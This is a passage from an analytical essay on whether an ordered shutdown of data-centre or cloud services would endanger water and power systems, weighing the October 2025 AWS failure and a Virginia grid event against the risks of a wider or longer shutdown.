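A sceptic can accept most of the six steps and still see little danger in 2026. Pumps and turbines run on local controllers, someone with access to a substation can still open a breaker by hand, and only a handful of grid control centres are in a cloud. The known effects of the October 2025 AWS failure on industrial sites were mostly losses of monitoring. In the July event in Virginia, the grid lost 3,800 MW of data-centre demand within moments and recovered.

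This is a strong case for a shutdown that affects a few sites for a few days. Most water and power customers would probably not notice, and a leader would be wrong to delay the order for fear of a blackout.

The evidence is weaker for a wider or longer shutdown. In Virginia the grid lost the data centres' demand, but the servers and anything they hosted may well have kept running on backup power. In the AWS failure the software stopped while the grid ran normally. Neither event is known to have combined the two losses, and neither lasted long enough to expose problems that take longer to appear, such as expiring certificates. The sceptic's case also depends on how little control software is in the cloud now, but NERC's planned cloud standards would let large control centres move there.
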